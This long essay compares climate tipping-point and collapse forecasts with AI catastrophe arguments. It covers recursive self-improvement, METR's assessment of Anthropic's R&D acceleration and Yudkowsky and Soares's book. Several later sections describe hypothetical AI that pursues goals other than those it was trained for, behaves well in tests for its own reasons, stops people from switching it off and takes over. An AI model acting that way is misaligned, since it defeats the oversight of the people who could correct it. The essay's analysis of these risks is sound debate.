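With f at 0.6, the total warming is 1.2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 degrees. The sum has no limit only when f reaches 1, because each round of warming is then as large as the last. The IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees for a doubling corresponds to an f between about 0.52 and 0.70. Scientists find it hard to rule out high warming because the same increase in f adds more warming when f is already high. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 degrees, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2 degrees. It is somewhat reassuring that the Earth was at least ten degrees warmer about 50 million years ago than in the nineteenth century, and the warming did not run away.

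Greenland's melting can still run away locally. Past its threshold, each metre of lost height leads to at least another metre of loss, but the process ends when the ice is gone. The planet settles at a finite temperature. So a person can consistently believe that several tipping points are close and that the planet will not warm without limit.

Confusing a change's trigger with its effect can make a modest feedback look like a runaway one. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a scientific review, reports that the collapse of the Amazon rainforest could add 3 to 4 degrees to global warming. This is almost certainly a misreading of a 2008 assessment by Lenton and colleagues, which gave 3 to 4 degrees as the warming that might trigger the collapse. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing the forest would add around 0.2 degrees.

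### When AI does the research

The equivalent fear about AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. As with climate, whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on one number.

Software efficiency is the amount of ability that developers get from a fixed amount of computing. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort, counting all the work anyone has ever done, yields r doublings of software efficiency. To double efficiency once, researchers must then multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each further doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every time software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. The next doubling therefore takes longer in proportion to the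 extra work, but half as long because of the extra speed:

**time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)**

If r is 1.5, the multiplier is about 0.79 and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace is steady, and if r is 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.19 and progress slows. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take around 4.4 years with r at 1.5 and almost 25 years with r at 0.8.

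With r at 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in under five years. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as software approached whatever limits exist. When r is below 1, software keeps improving without a ceiling, but more and more slowly, whereas warming levels off at a fixed total when f is below 1.

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that research needs only labour. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and large experiments use a lot of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so doubling the labour while holding the chips fixed raises research output by only about 41%. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1/r − 1/2. With an r of 1.5, the multiplier is 1.12, so progress that would have accelerated now slows. It accelerates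 only if r exceeds 2. But better software may reduce the computing that experiments need, and companies keep buying more chips.

Nobody has measured r well enough to settle the question. In a 2025 model, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That range includes both a rapid explosion and a gradual slowdown. Even a high r would not be a point of no return, because people could still switch off the chips unless the AI could stop them. Acceleration matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

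### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had to rely on what AI companies chose to disclose about the speed of their research. For example, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice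 as Fast* (2026), they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

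METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment, and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The estimate is still the best available, but anyone who relies on it is trusting METR's judgement as well as its data.

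Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it implies that researchers are working enormously faster. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If growth in compute has not sped up, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. In her model, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a productivity gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a different assumption about experiments would change her estimate considerably.

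She warns in her subtitle that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the finding similarly and notes that it is several months ahead of the AI 2027 forecast. He emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

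A single doubling of speed, however, can't show whether the loop feeds itself, because progress could have moved to a faster pace and stayed there, as it might after one good invention. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared several trend lines in April and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and were largely a new technique. METR's 80% estimate suggests that AI's own contribution has grown since then. Showing that r is high enough for an explosion would require the pace to keep rising while the supply of chips did not.

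### Do "tipping points" confuse people?

Some climate researchers would like their colleagues to use the phrase "tipping point" much less. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) write that the term began in studies of white families leaving American neighbourhoods as Black families moved in. Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller made it famous, and climate scientists adopted it a few years later, partly to create urgency.

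Kopp and colleagues first object that the phrase "tipping point" combines three properties that need not occur together, namely being abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Scientists once regarded the shrinking of Arctic summer sea ice as a tipping point, but it appears to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. There may not even be a definite point, since in at least some climate models the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.

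Their second complaint is that fear of a distant and uncertain threshold attracts attention without leading to action. They argue that floods and heatwaves do more to change policy because people can see them happening. They also suspect that the phrase encourages doomism, a worry *Nature* raised in a 2006 editorial.

The first complaint is well supported, but the second is closer to a hypothesis, as Kopp and colleagues largely acknowledge. They cite an experiment in which some people read about steady climate change and others read about tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or whether they believed action would work. This result gives no reason to think that talk of tipping points motivates people, nor does it show that such talk makes them fatalistic.

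Other researchers, however, find the term useful. *Tipping into Confusion*, a blog post about the critique, describes it as shorthand for a system whose feedbacks change. Manjana Milkoreit, a sociologist at the University of Oslo, found in 2017 that many climate negotiators confused tipping points with the temperature targets they were negotiating. She still contributed to the 2025 report, and told ScienceAlert, in *Mass coral die-offs confirm first breach of a major climate tipping point*, that the important thing was "not to turn away and ignore this problem". The report also describes "positive" tipping points, such as the spread of cheap solar power, which partly answers the charge of fatalism.

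Uncertainty about where a threshold lies is also a reason for caution. A driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere in the fog ahead should slow down sooner than one who can see the edge. Kopp and colleagues would probably agree, since they want researchers to describe such dangers as "potential surprises" and plan for them without implying that anyone knows the temperature at which they begin.

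### The 1.5-degree target and "AGI"

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 degrees and to try to limit it to 1.5. They chose these figures by weighing economic harm, the needs of the most vulnerable countries and what seemed politically achievable. Many people nevertheless came to see 1.5 degrees as a cliff edge, and phrases such as "the 1.5°C tipping point" became common.

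Then 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5 degrees. The target refers to an average over many years, so some reports describe the world as having crossed the line while others put warming at about 1.4 degrees. Damage from heat and storms continued to grow in 2024, but it was the same kind of damage as at 1.4 degrees, only a little more severe. Kopp and colleagues fear that people who believed in a cliff at 1.5 degrees may give up, and that people who notice it did not appear may trust scientists less.

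They are a little hard on Armstrong McKay and colleagues when they call the review's title provocative because it found nothing special about 1.5 degrees. Four of the review's best estimates are exactly 1.5 degrees, so the risk rises noticeably around there. But the ranges for those four run from 0.8 to 3 degrees, and the difference in risk between 1.49 and 1.51 degrees is no greater than between 1.59 and 1.61.

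Anthropic has a comparable threshold in its safety policy. The company treats progress as dramatically accelerated when AI makes it twice as fast as the best pace sustained before AI contributed much. In August 2026 it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that document expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Like the 1.5-degree limit, the threshold is useful because it commits people to act at an agreed point, even though AI's behaviour does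 not change between 1.97 and 2.

People often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sharp threshold too, in phrases such as "before AGI" and "after AGI". OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but other definitions differ. Parts of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, so in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. Yet abilities do not all arrive at once. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training. Whether AGI is already here or still years away therefore depends on the definition.

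The AI case may still involve a real point of no return, which the 1.5-degree target is not. It would be the moment when people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. That could happen before a system meets anyone's definition of AGI, long afterwards, or never. It depends as much on who controls the computers and how closely they monitor the system as on how intelligent the system is, so no test score can predict when it will happen.

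## Is catastrophe said to be inevitable or avoidable?

A forecaster may claim that catastrophe will happen whatever people do, that it will happen unless people act, or that it will happen if somebody does a particular thing. Someone who thinks a point of no return has passed makes a different kind of forecast from someone who thinks it lies ahead.

| Who | What they expect | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
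| McPherson | Human extinction within years | None |
| Bendell in 2018 | Near-term collapse of society | None |
| Extinction Rebellion | A serious risk of collapse | Unless governments act |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |

"Unless" and "if" are logically similar, since "unless we cut emissions" means much the same as "if we go on emitting". The difference is in what people have to do. Stopping warming takes new action by billions of people, while avoiding superintelligence takes only restraint by a few companies. But those companies are already trying to build it, so somebody would have to stop them.

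Franzen is hard to place in the table because he was forecasting human choices when he claimed that the world would miss the two-degree target. Such forecasts often sound like claims about physics, and much of the argument over inevitability arises because people confuse the two.

### Bendell's case for inevitable collapse

Bendell began his 2018 paper by arguing that the IPCC works slowly and has underestimated the pace of change, so he looked at recent measurements himself. He saw "non-linear" change, meaning change at an unsteady rate, in many of those taken since 2014. He inferred that the damage would arrive far sooner than straight-line projections suggest, and that warming no longer followed human emissions, in which case cutting emissions could not stop the warming.

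Bendell relied heavily on two feedbacks. One was the loss of Arctic sea ice, which exposes darker water. He cited the physicist Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free Arctic summer within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming from human carbon dioxide. Bendell concluded that this alone made the IPCC's calculations redundant.

The other feedback was the release of methane frozen in the Arctic seabed. Data from the blog Arctic News showed methane rising by 35 parts per billion in a year at middle altitudes, but by only about 15 at the surface, where most sensors are on land. Bendell thought the difference could mean methane was escaping from the sea.

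He also cited an estimate that the carbon dioxide already in the air would eventually cause more than five degrees of warming. He then moved to forecasts of failing harvests, such as a 6 to 23% fall in India's wheat yields by the 2050s, and from there to starvation, war and collapse. He did not define collapse or explain how losses of that size would bring down a society.

Bendell thought people chose a scenario partly because it was a story they could live with. He wrote that he had "chosen to interpret the information" as indicating inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction.

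### The rebuttal from inside the movement

The best-known reply came from two physics doctoral students and a biology graduate who belonged to Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) agreed that collapse was plausible if governments did too little, but denied that anyone had shown it to be inevitable.

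On sea ice, they cited a research summary that put the extra warming from ice-free summers at 0.15 to 0.2 degrees, about half of which had already happened. Wadhams's figure was about 0.4 degrees, which would require the Arctic to be ice-free all year.

They pointed out that microbes in the sediment and water consume much of the methane before it reaches the air. Permafrost and frozen seabed deposits released about 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels. Researchers had traced most of the recent rise in methane to farming, wetlands and gas leaks outside the polar regions. Bendell's altitude figures were consistent with these sources as well as with a leak from the Arctic seabed.

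Their simplest point was that "non-linear" does not mean "unstoppable". Children grow non-linearly, but they stop growing when they reach adulthood. The IPCC's climate models are also non-linear, because they include many of the feedbacks Bendell thought were missing.

Nicholas and colleagues were sometimes unfair to Bendell. They accused him of relying on a single paper about frozen methane without mentioning any that disagreed, but he had described a 2017 review that found no evidence for predicting a sudden release. He objected that the Arctic had too few sensors to settle the matter. That was a reason for uncertainty, but he needed evidence that the methane was escaping.

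In his reply, *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, published by openDemocracy, Bendell alleged 26 misrepresentations. He wrote, correctly, that he had never opposed cutting emissions and had called such work "more critical than ever". He also described the expectation of collapse as "debatable but plausible", though he added that he still considered collapse unavoidable himself.

### How "inevitable" became "already under way"

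Thirteen days after the rebuttal, Bendell released a revised paper. He now wrote of a collapse that "I believe to be" inevitable, and said the paper did not prove that it was. He said proof would require discussing politics, economics and culture, and that his conclusion rested on an overview of those subjects that he had not yet published. He removed the Arctic News figures, specified that Wadhams's 50% figure applied to a year-round loss of ice, and conceded that non-linear change need not be exponential. He also defined collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of feeding, sheltering and protecting themselves and of finding pleasure, identity and meaning.

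The revision introduced a new error. Bendell wrote that two reputable scientists had calculated a 20% chance of human extinction this century. The 2017 paper he cited, by Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, concerned a one in twenty (5%) chance of very severe warming and did not estimate the probability of extinction.

In his 2023 Resilience essay, *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable*, Bendell wrote that he had been wrong only because collapse had already begun when he predicted it. He accepted the criticism that he had not properly defined collapse in 2018, and now called it "a process, not an event". By 2026, in *The Deep Adaptation Framework*, he dated its start to around 2015 and thought it might take a long time to unfold. He expected most people to experience it as a rising cost of living.

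Bendell's claim that collapse has begun is much weaker than the one that made him famous. In 2018 he told readers that they would have no running water and would fear being killed before they starved. Higher food and fuel prices cause real hardship, but countries have often recovered from them. Bendell answers that the present declines count as a collapse because they cannot be reversed. Nobody can yet observe whether they are irreversible, so his claim still depends on a forecast.

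### What happens to warming when emissions stop

Many people believe that past emissions have committed the world to decades of further warming. Climate scientists test this by running models in which carbon dioxide emissions suddenly fall to zero. They call the resulting temperature change the "zero emissions commitment".

After emissions stop, two processes have opposite effects on surface temperature. The deep ocean is still cold and draws heat from the surface, but it draws less as it warms, so the surface warms further. Meanwhile, the sea and plants continue to absorb carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect. In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model to ten large ones and found that after 50 years the decline in ocean heat uptake had warmed the surface by about 0.2 degrees and the loss of carbon dioxide had cooled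 it by about 0.2.

MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared simulations from 18 models in which emissions stopped after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly a third more than people have emitted since 1850. Fifty years later, temperatures had fallen by an average of 0.07 degrees, with individual models ranging from 0.36 degrees of cooling to 0.29 degrees of warming.

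The belief in locked-in warming owes much to the IPCC's 2007 report, which featured a different calculation, the warming that would follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed constant. But the sea and land absorb carbon dioxide every year, so people would have to keep emitting it to hold the amount constant. MacDougall and colleagues explain that most of that "warming in the pipeline" would therefore come from future emissions. Bendell's figure of more than five degrees of warming from carbon dioxide already in the air is hard to reconcile with these results, and he dropped it in 2020.

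The finding covers only carbon dioxide. Burning coal and oil also produces particles that reflect sunlight, and these fall out of the air within weeks, so ending all emissions would cause some warming at first. In one earlier model, temperatures fell for a few decades and then rose by half a degree over 1,000 years. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* warns that policymakers overlook the chance of significant further warming.

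Ice and oceans also respond slowly. Nicholas and colleagues expected the sea to rise by around a metre over a few centuries even if governments met the 1.5-degree target. Some losses are unavoidable, and Bendell was right to want people to prepare for them.

The finding shows that people could stop most of the warming, but it doesn't make zero emissions likely. Existing power stations, steelworks and cars will keep emitting for decades unless their owners retire them early, and the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) describes current policies as well off track.

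### Why the projections for 2100 have fallen

Projected warming has fallen. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United Nations Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. Its 2025 report projected 2.8 degrees under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5 if governments keep all their pledges, which they may not do. Part of the latest drop came from a change of method, but most of the decline since 2015 reflects new policies and the falling cost of solar power, wind power and batteries.

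The same changes have made the highest emissions scenario out of date. Its original version, RCP8.5, assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes how the researchers preparing scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped RCP8.5's successor as "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. Some critics had thought the scenario implausible from the start, so its removal is not purely a success for climate policy.

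President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But the highest-emissions scenario projected what would happen if emissions rose that far, and it isn't wrong just because they didn't. He would have had a better case against people who presented the scenario as the world's expected path. Bendell did so in 2020, when he wrote that "current emissions pathways" led to more than six degrees of warming by 2100, a figure from French models that had used the highest-emissions scenario.

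Even in the lowest of the new scenarios, warming no longer stays below 1.5 degrees, according to the World Climate Research Programme. In the highest, it could still exceed four degrees by 2100, because climate sensitivity may be higher than the best estimate. Both extremes now look less likely, which suggests that human choices still affect the outcome.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

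Yudkowsky sounded almost fatalistic in a 2022 post about dying "with dignity". In their 2025 book, he and Soares are almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they treat building it as a choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that training models to finish long and difficult tasks favours systems that work around obstacles to reach a goal. They regard such a system as wanting things, whether or not it feels anything.

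Next they argue that the AI's goals will not match what its makers trained for. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and produced people who like ice cream and who invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Nobody could easily have predicted that from the original pressure to find energy. Training might likewise produce a system that is helpful in its training environment but prefers something strange once it has more options.

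Yudkowsky and Soares then consider why such a system might spare humanity, and reject each reason. They argue that it would gain little by trading with people, because it could build machines that work better. It would not leave people alone either, because they might build a rival, and it could use the energy and materials they depend on. They don't claim to know how it would win. They compare the situation to chess against a far stronger program, where a beginner can predict the defeat but not the moves.

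Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the design. This is harder with a space probe, because nobody can repair it after launch. The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that superintelligence poses a similar problem, because developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the first real test comes when failure is fatal.

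They propose an international treaty to stop the AI race, with inspectors monitoring even small clusters of advanced chips and governments prepared to use force against illegal data centres. They point out that people once expected a nuclear war, and that leaders who understood the danger avoided one.

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, found the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution could not inspect a brain or plan ahead, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a model in many situations, look inside it for warning signs, and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers understand too little of what they find inside a model, and that a clever system may have its own reasons for behaving well in tests.

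MacAskill also objected that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic. A system might have some odd preferences and still care about people, or prefer a safe bargain to a risky rebellion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a little care is not enough, because a system with many preferences could satisfy the few that concern people in a way that leaves no one free, or even alive. That is possible, but they give less reason to think it is nearly certain.

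Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, argued in her review that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a sudden leap in AI ability. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from smaller failures and use weaker systems to help control stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system that could defeat humanity. This is true, but the danger at that point depends on how different the system is from the last one people controlled. If it is only slightly more capable, developers can learn a good deal about it from evidence on earlier systems.

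These objections weaken the case for near-certain catastrophe more than the case for worry. A government could reject most of the confidence in the book's title, put the risk nearer the 30% or more that Christiano's estimates imply, and still think it reckless to build the AI the book warns about.

Many people in the industry reply that somebody will build it anyway, so one company's restraint would achieve nothing. Like Franzen's argument, this is a forecast about people. It may be right about a company acting alone, but it doesn't show that a treaty covering every company would fail.

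### Does inevitability mean doing nothing?

Ancient philosophers called the step from "it will happen" to "there is no point in acting" the idle argument. Cicero set it out in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, you will die either way. One or the other is fated, so calling the doctor is pointless.

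The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus identified the mistake in concluding that action is pointless because an outcome is fated. If you are fated to recover because you call the doctor, then the call is fated too, so "you will recover" does not imply "you will recover whatever you do". Similarly, a forecast of 2.8 degrees of warming already includes the efforts people are expected to make, and warming would be greater if they read the forecast and stopped making those efforts.

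Chrysippus's reply does not answer someone who claims that collapse will follow whatever people do. Suppose that claim is true. Let H₁ be the total harm if people cut emissions and prepare, and H₀ the harm if they do neither. Inevitability means only that both are large enough to count as collapse. The reason to act is the difference:

**harm avoided = H₀ − H₁**

Serious efforts could save lives even if they didn't prevent collapse. For example, using invented figures, if collapse killed three billion people without those efforts and one billion with them, they would save two billion lives.

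Real differences appear well below that scale. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees. People emit around 42 billion tonnes a year, so a five-year delay in ending emissions adds nearly 0.1 degrees. *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes* (King, 2025) found in simulations that five more years of high emissions made a significant difference to local temperatures for most of the world's population.

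Nicholas and colleagues partly accepted the idle argument themselves when they wrote that if collapse were inevitable, it would make no sense to protest against governments that would soon fall. But they also insisted that collapse comes in degrees and that limiting the damage always makes sense. The second point undermines the first, because a government with ten years left can still limit the damage by closing coal plants and storing grain.

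If collapse is coming, that changes what people ought to do. Money spent on a sea wall that nobody will be able to maintain might do more good in seed banks or local clinics. A false belief in collapse could therefore lead even people who stay active to fund the wrong projects. That risk is a better reason to check Bendell's evidence than the fear that his readers will give up.

Unlike collapse, extinction does not come in degrees. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone no matter what people did, they could influence little except how soon it happened. Even then, a ten-year delay would give most people alive today another decade of life.

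## What does it mean to accept defeat with dignity?

Bendell and Yudkowsky both advised people who expect to lose on how to use the time they have left. Bendell told his readers to prepare for collapse, grieve and look after one another, while Yudkowsky told his to keep trying to prevent extinction but stop counting on success.

### The four questions of Deep Adaptation

Bendell organised Deep Adaptation around questions rather than instructions. The 2018 paper had three, and he added reconciliation in January 2019.

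| Name | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | What do people most want to keep, and how? | Learning to make drugs such as aspirin on a small scale |
| Relinquishment | What should they let go of so as not to make matters worse? | Withdrawing from a vulnerable coastline |
| Restoration | What could they bring back to help them cope? | Eating what is in season |
| Reconciliation | With whom and what could they make peace? | Accepting one's own death, or ending a quarrel between generations |

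Engineers usually call a system resilient if it recovers and carries on as before. Bendell preferred the psychologists' meaning, in which a person may recover from a loss with a changed identity and different priorities. A fishing town that lost its harbour could be resilient in this sense if its people relinquished the place and moved inland together to keep their community.

Reconciliation was Bendell's response to his own readers. In *People need hope, Jem*, Bendell (2019) explained that some people whom his earlier paper had made aware of the threat were now calling for any measure that might stop collapse, however draconian. He still thought bold cuts in emissions were essential, but he feared that frightened people would turn on each other.

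Bendell also compared telling people to keep hoping with telling a terminally ill patient not to give up, which can leave the patient struggling when they might have discovered what still mattered to them. The comparison assumes that collapse is certain, which he had not shown. Hope rarely cures a terminal illness, but public beliefs about the climate do affect how much carbon dioxide people emit.

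He proposed "radical hope" in place of hope for a rescue. He took the idea partly from Native American elders who saw that their way of life was ending and chose a new hope that was still possible. He wrote that people could try to slow climate change and reduce the harm because it was the right way to live, "not because it will work".

In practice, much of Deep Adaptation consists of people talking to each other online. The Deep Adaptation Forum, the movement's main network, holds mostly free Zoom events for adults who accept that collapse is likely. Its grief circles, usually monthly, include poetry, music, ritual and "less talking", and the Forum asks people not to come about a recent personal bereavement. There are also "death cafés" for discussing mortality. The academic paper *Group facilitation on societal disruption and collapse* recommends that such groups make room for difficult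 emotions and uncertainty. Some members later turn to practical work. Slater and Bendell write in *Why Deep Adaptation needs re-localisation* that a growing number are working to make local economies more self-reliant.

The Forum tells newcomers that they should still try to slow climate change, but "not with the idea we will succeed". It adds that many people become more politically active once they expect collapse. Andrew Medhurst gives himself as an example in his review of Bendell's later book, *Breaking Together*. He read the 2018 paper and left banking to volunteer for Extinction Rebellion. People like him are easy to find because they write about their experience, which someone who read the paper and stopped caring would be unlikely to do.

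### Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was as pessimistic about AI companies as about the machines. He imagined researchers finding a sign that a system might be planning to deceive them. Their managers would carry on because they couldn't be sure the sign was real and had rivals close behind. If the most careful companies did stop, he expected a less careful one to destroy the world about a year later. He still thought it would be more dignified for someone to have given the warning than for nobody to have looked.

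The April 1 date made it hard to know how seriously to take Yudkowsky's post, and it let readers who couldn't bear its message treat it as a joke. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky says that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and advises the reader to decide by working out what is true.

Most people who knew Yudkowsky did not take his "death with dignity" post as a joke. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish treated it as a serious proposal in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it at other times, and thought that only the claim to be announcing it on MIRI's behalf might be a joke. MIRI later quoted Yudkowsky as writing in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

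### How to measure dignity

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical definition: an improvement in humanity's log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives a measure in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the odds:

**dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)**

Doubling the odds of survival counts as an improvement of one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50% to about 67% also doubles them, from 1:1 to 2:1. The two improvements are about equal by this measure, although the first adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 17.

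Yudkowsky pictured progress toward survival as movement along an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If a year of good work always doubles humanity's odds of survival (a gain of one bit), it raises the probability about 17 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1%. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance seemed to be around 50%, and that by 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

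Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so seven bits would raise a 1% chance to about 56%. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity would, in principle, mean not dying at all, but he told readers not to set their hearts on it. If the chance is 1%, a person who will be satisfied only by survival is almost sure to be disappointed, while one who wants to add a tenth of a bit could reasonably expect to manage it.

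Log-odds and probability give the same ranking of two ways to reduce the same risk, because one rises whenever the other does. Their rankings can differ when someone compares different causes. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of survival adds one bit of log-odds but only one millionth to the probability. Probabilities are therefore the better guide for choosing between AI safety and malaria, because bits can make a nearly hopeless project look as worthwhile as a promising one.

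### The warning against rash acts

Yudkowsky spent much of the post arguing that not every desperate scheme is worth trying, even if everyone is going to die anyway.

Yudkowsky first warned against self-deception. Someone with a clever plan may say that it has to work, because otherwise all is lost, and then act as if it will. He objected that people seldom stop at one such assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with, say, a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has less than a 1% chance of being real. He thought any help would come from an unexpected direction, and only people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation could use it.

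He was just as firmly opposed to lying, causing public panic and breaking ordinary moral rules. He gave the example of robbing a bank to help the poor, which looks good only if you count the money and ignore the damage to trust and to the cause's reputation. He thought extreme acts would fail for similar reasons, so he saw no point in giving up one's ethics for them. He admitted that some of his admirers might not have absorbed this.

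*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes April 2022 as a time when many people became much more pessimistic. It repeats the advice its writer gave them then, which included being gentle with themselves and not acting rashly or alone.

### What each counts as success

Bendell and Yudkowsky both give reasons to act that don't depend on expecting to win, but they differ over what the action is for. Bendell can count any suffering that people avoid as a success, because collapse can be more or less severe. Extinction has no degrees, so the only partial success Yudkowsky can count is making it less likely.

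A grief circle in which people comfort one another succeeds by Bendell's standard, whatever happens to the climate. By Yudkowsky's standard, it earns no dignity unless the participants go back to work and improve the odds of survival. Suppose campaigners lobby for a ban on superintelligence and narrowly lose. Yudkowsky would give them credit if their lobbying had made a ban more likely at the time. Bendell might well admire them too, but for acting lovingly and truthfully.

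Bendell's kind of success is easier to see than Yudkowsky's, because people can report whether a circle helped them. Nobody can observe humanity's log-odds of survival, so a claim to have raised them rests on judgement. But Bendell's standard gives less protection against giving up too soon. A group could become calmer and kinder every year while neglecting a measure that would have prevented the collapse. Yudkowsky's readers have to keep asking whether their actions affect the outcome.

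### Demoralising, or just honest?

Critics said much the same about both men. World Literature Today's *Finding Freedom amidst Climate Collapse* reports that Bendell was accused of being unscientific, defeatist and counterproductive. He answered in his paper that considering collapse had not made his mature students apathetic or depressed. However, the students had discussed it together in a supportive setting, whereas most people who download a paper read it alone.

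Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log-odds, but he found the slogan "demotivating and depressing". It doesn't help that "death with dignity" is also a slogan of the campaign for assisted dying, where the patient has usually stopped looking for a cure. Ladish preferred a phrase from card games, "playing to your outs". An out is a card that could still turn a losing position into a win, and a good player who is behind plays as if it might come. He conceded that this could tempt people into the comfortable assumptions Yudkowsky warned about. Some readers had a worse fear, that it would encourage violence. In the discussion headed *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy*, one of them advised keeping it simple by promoting alignment research and persuading friends.

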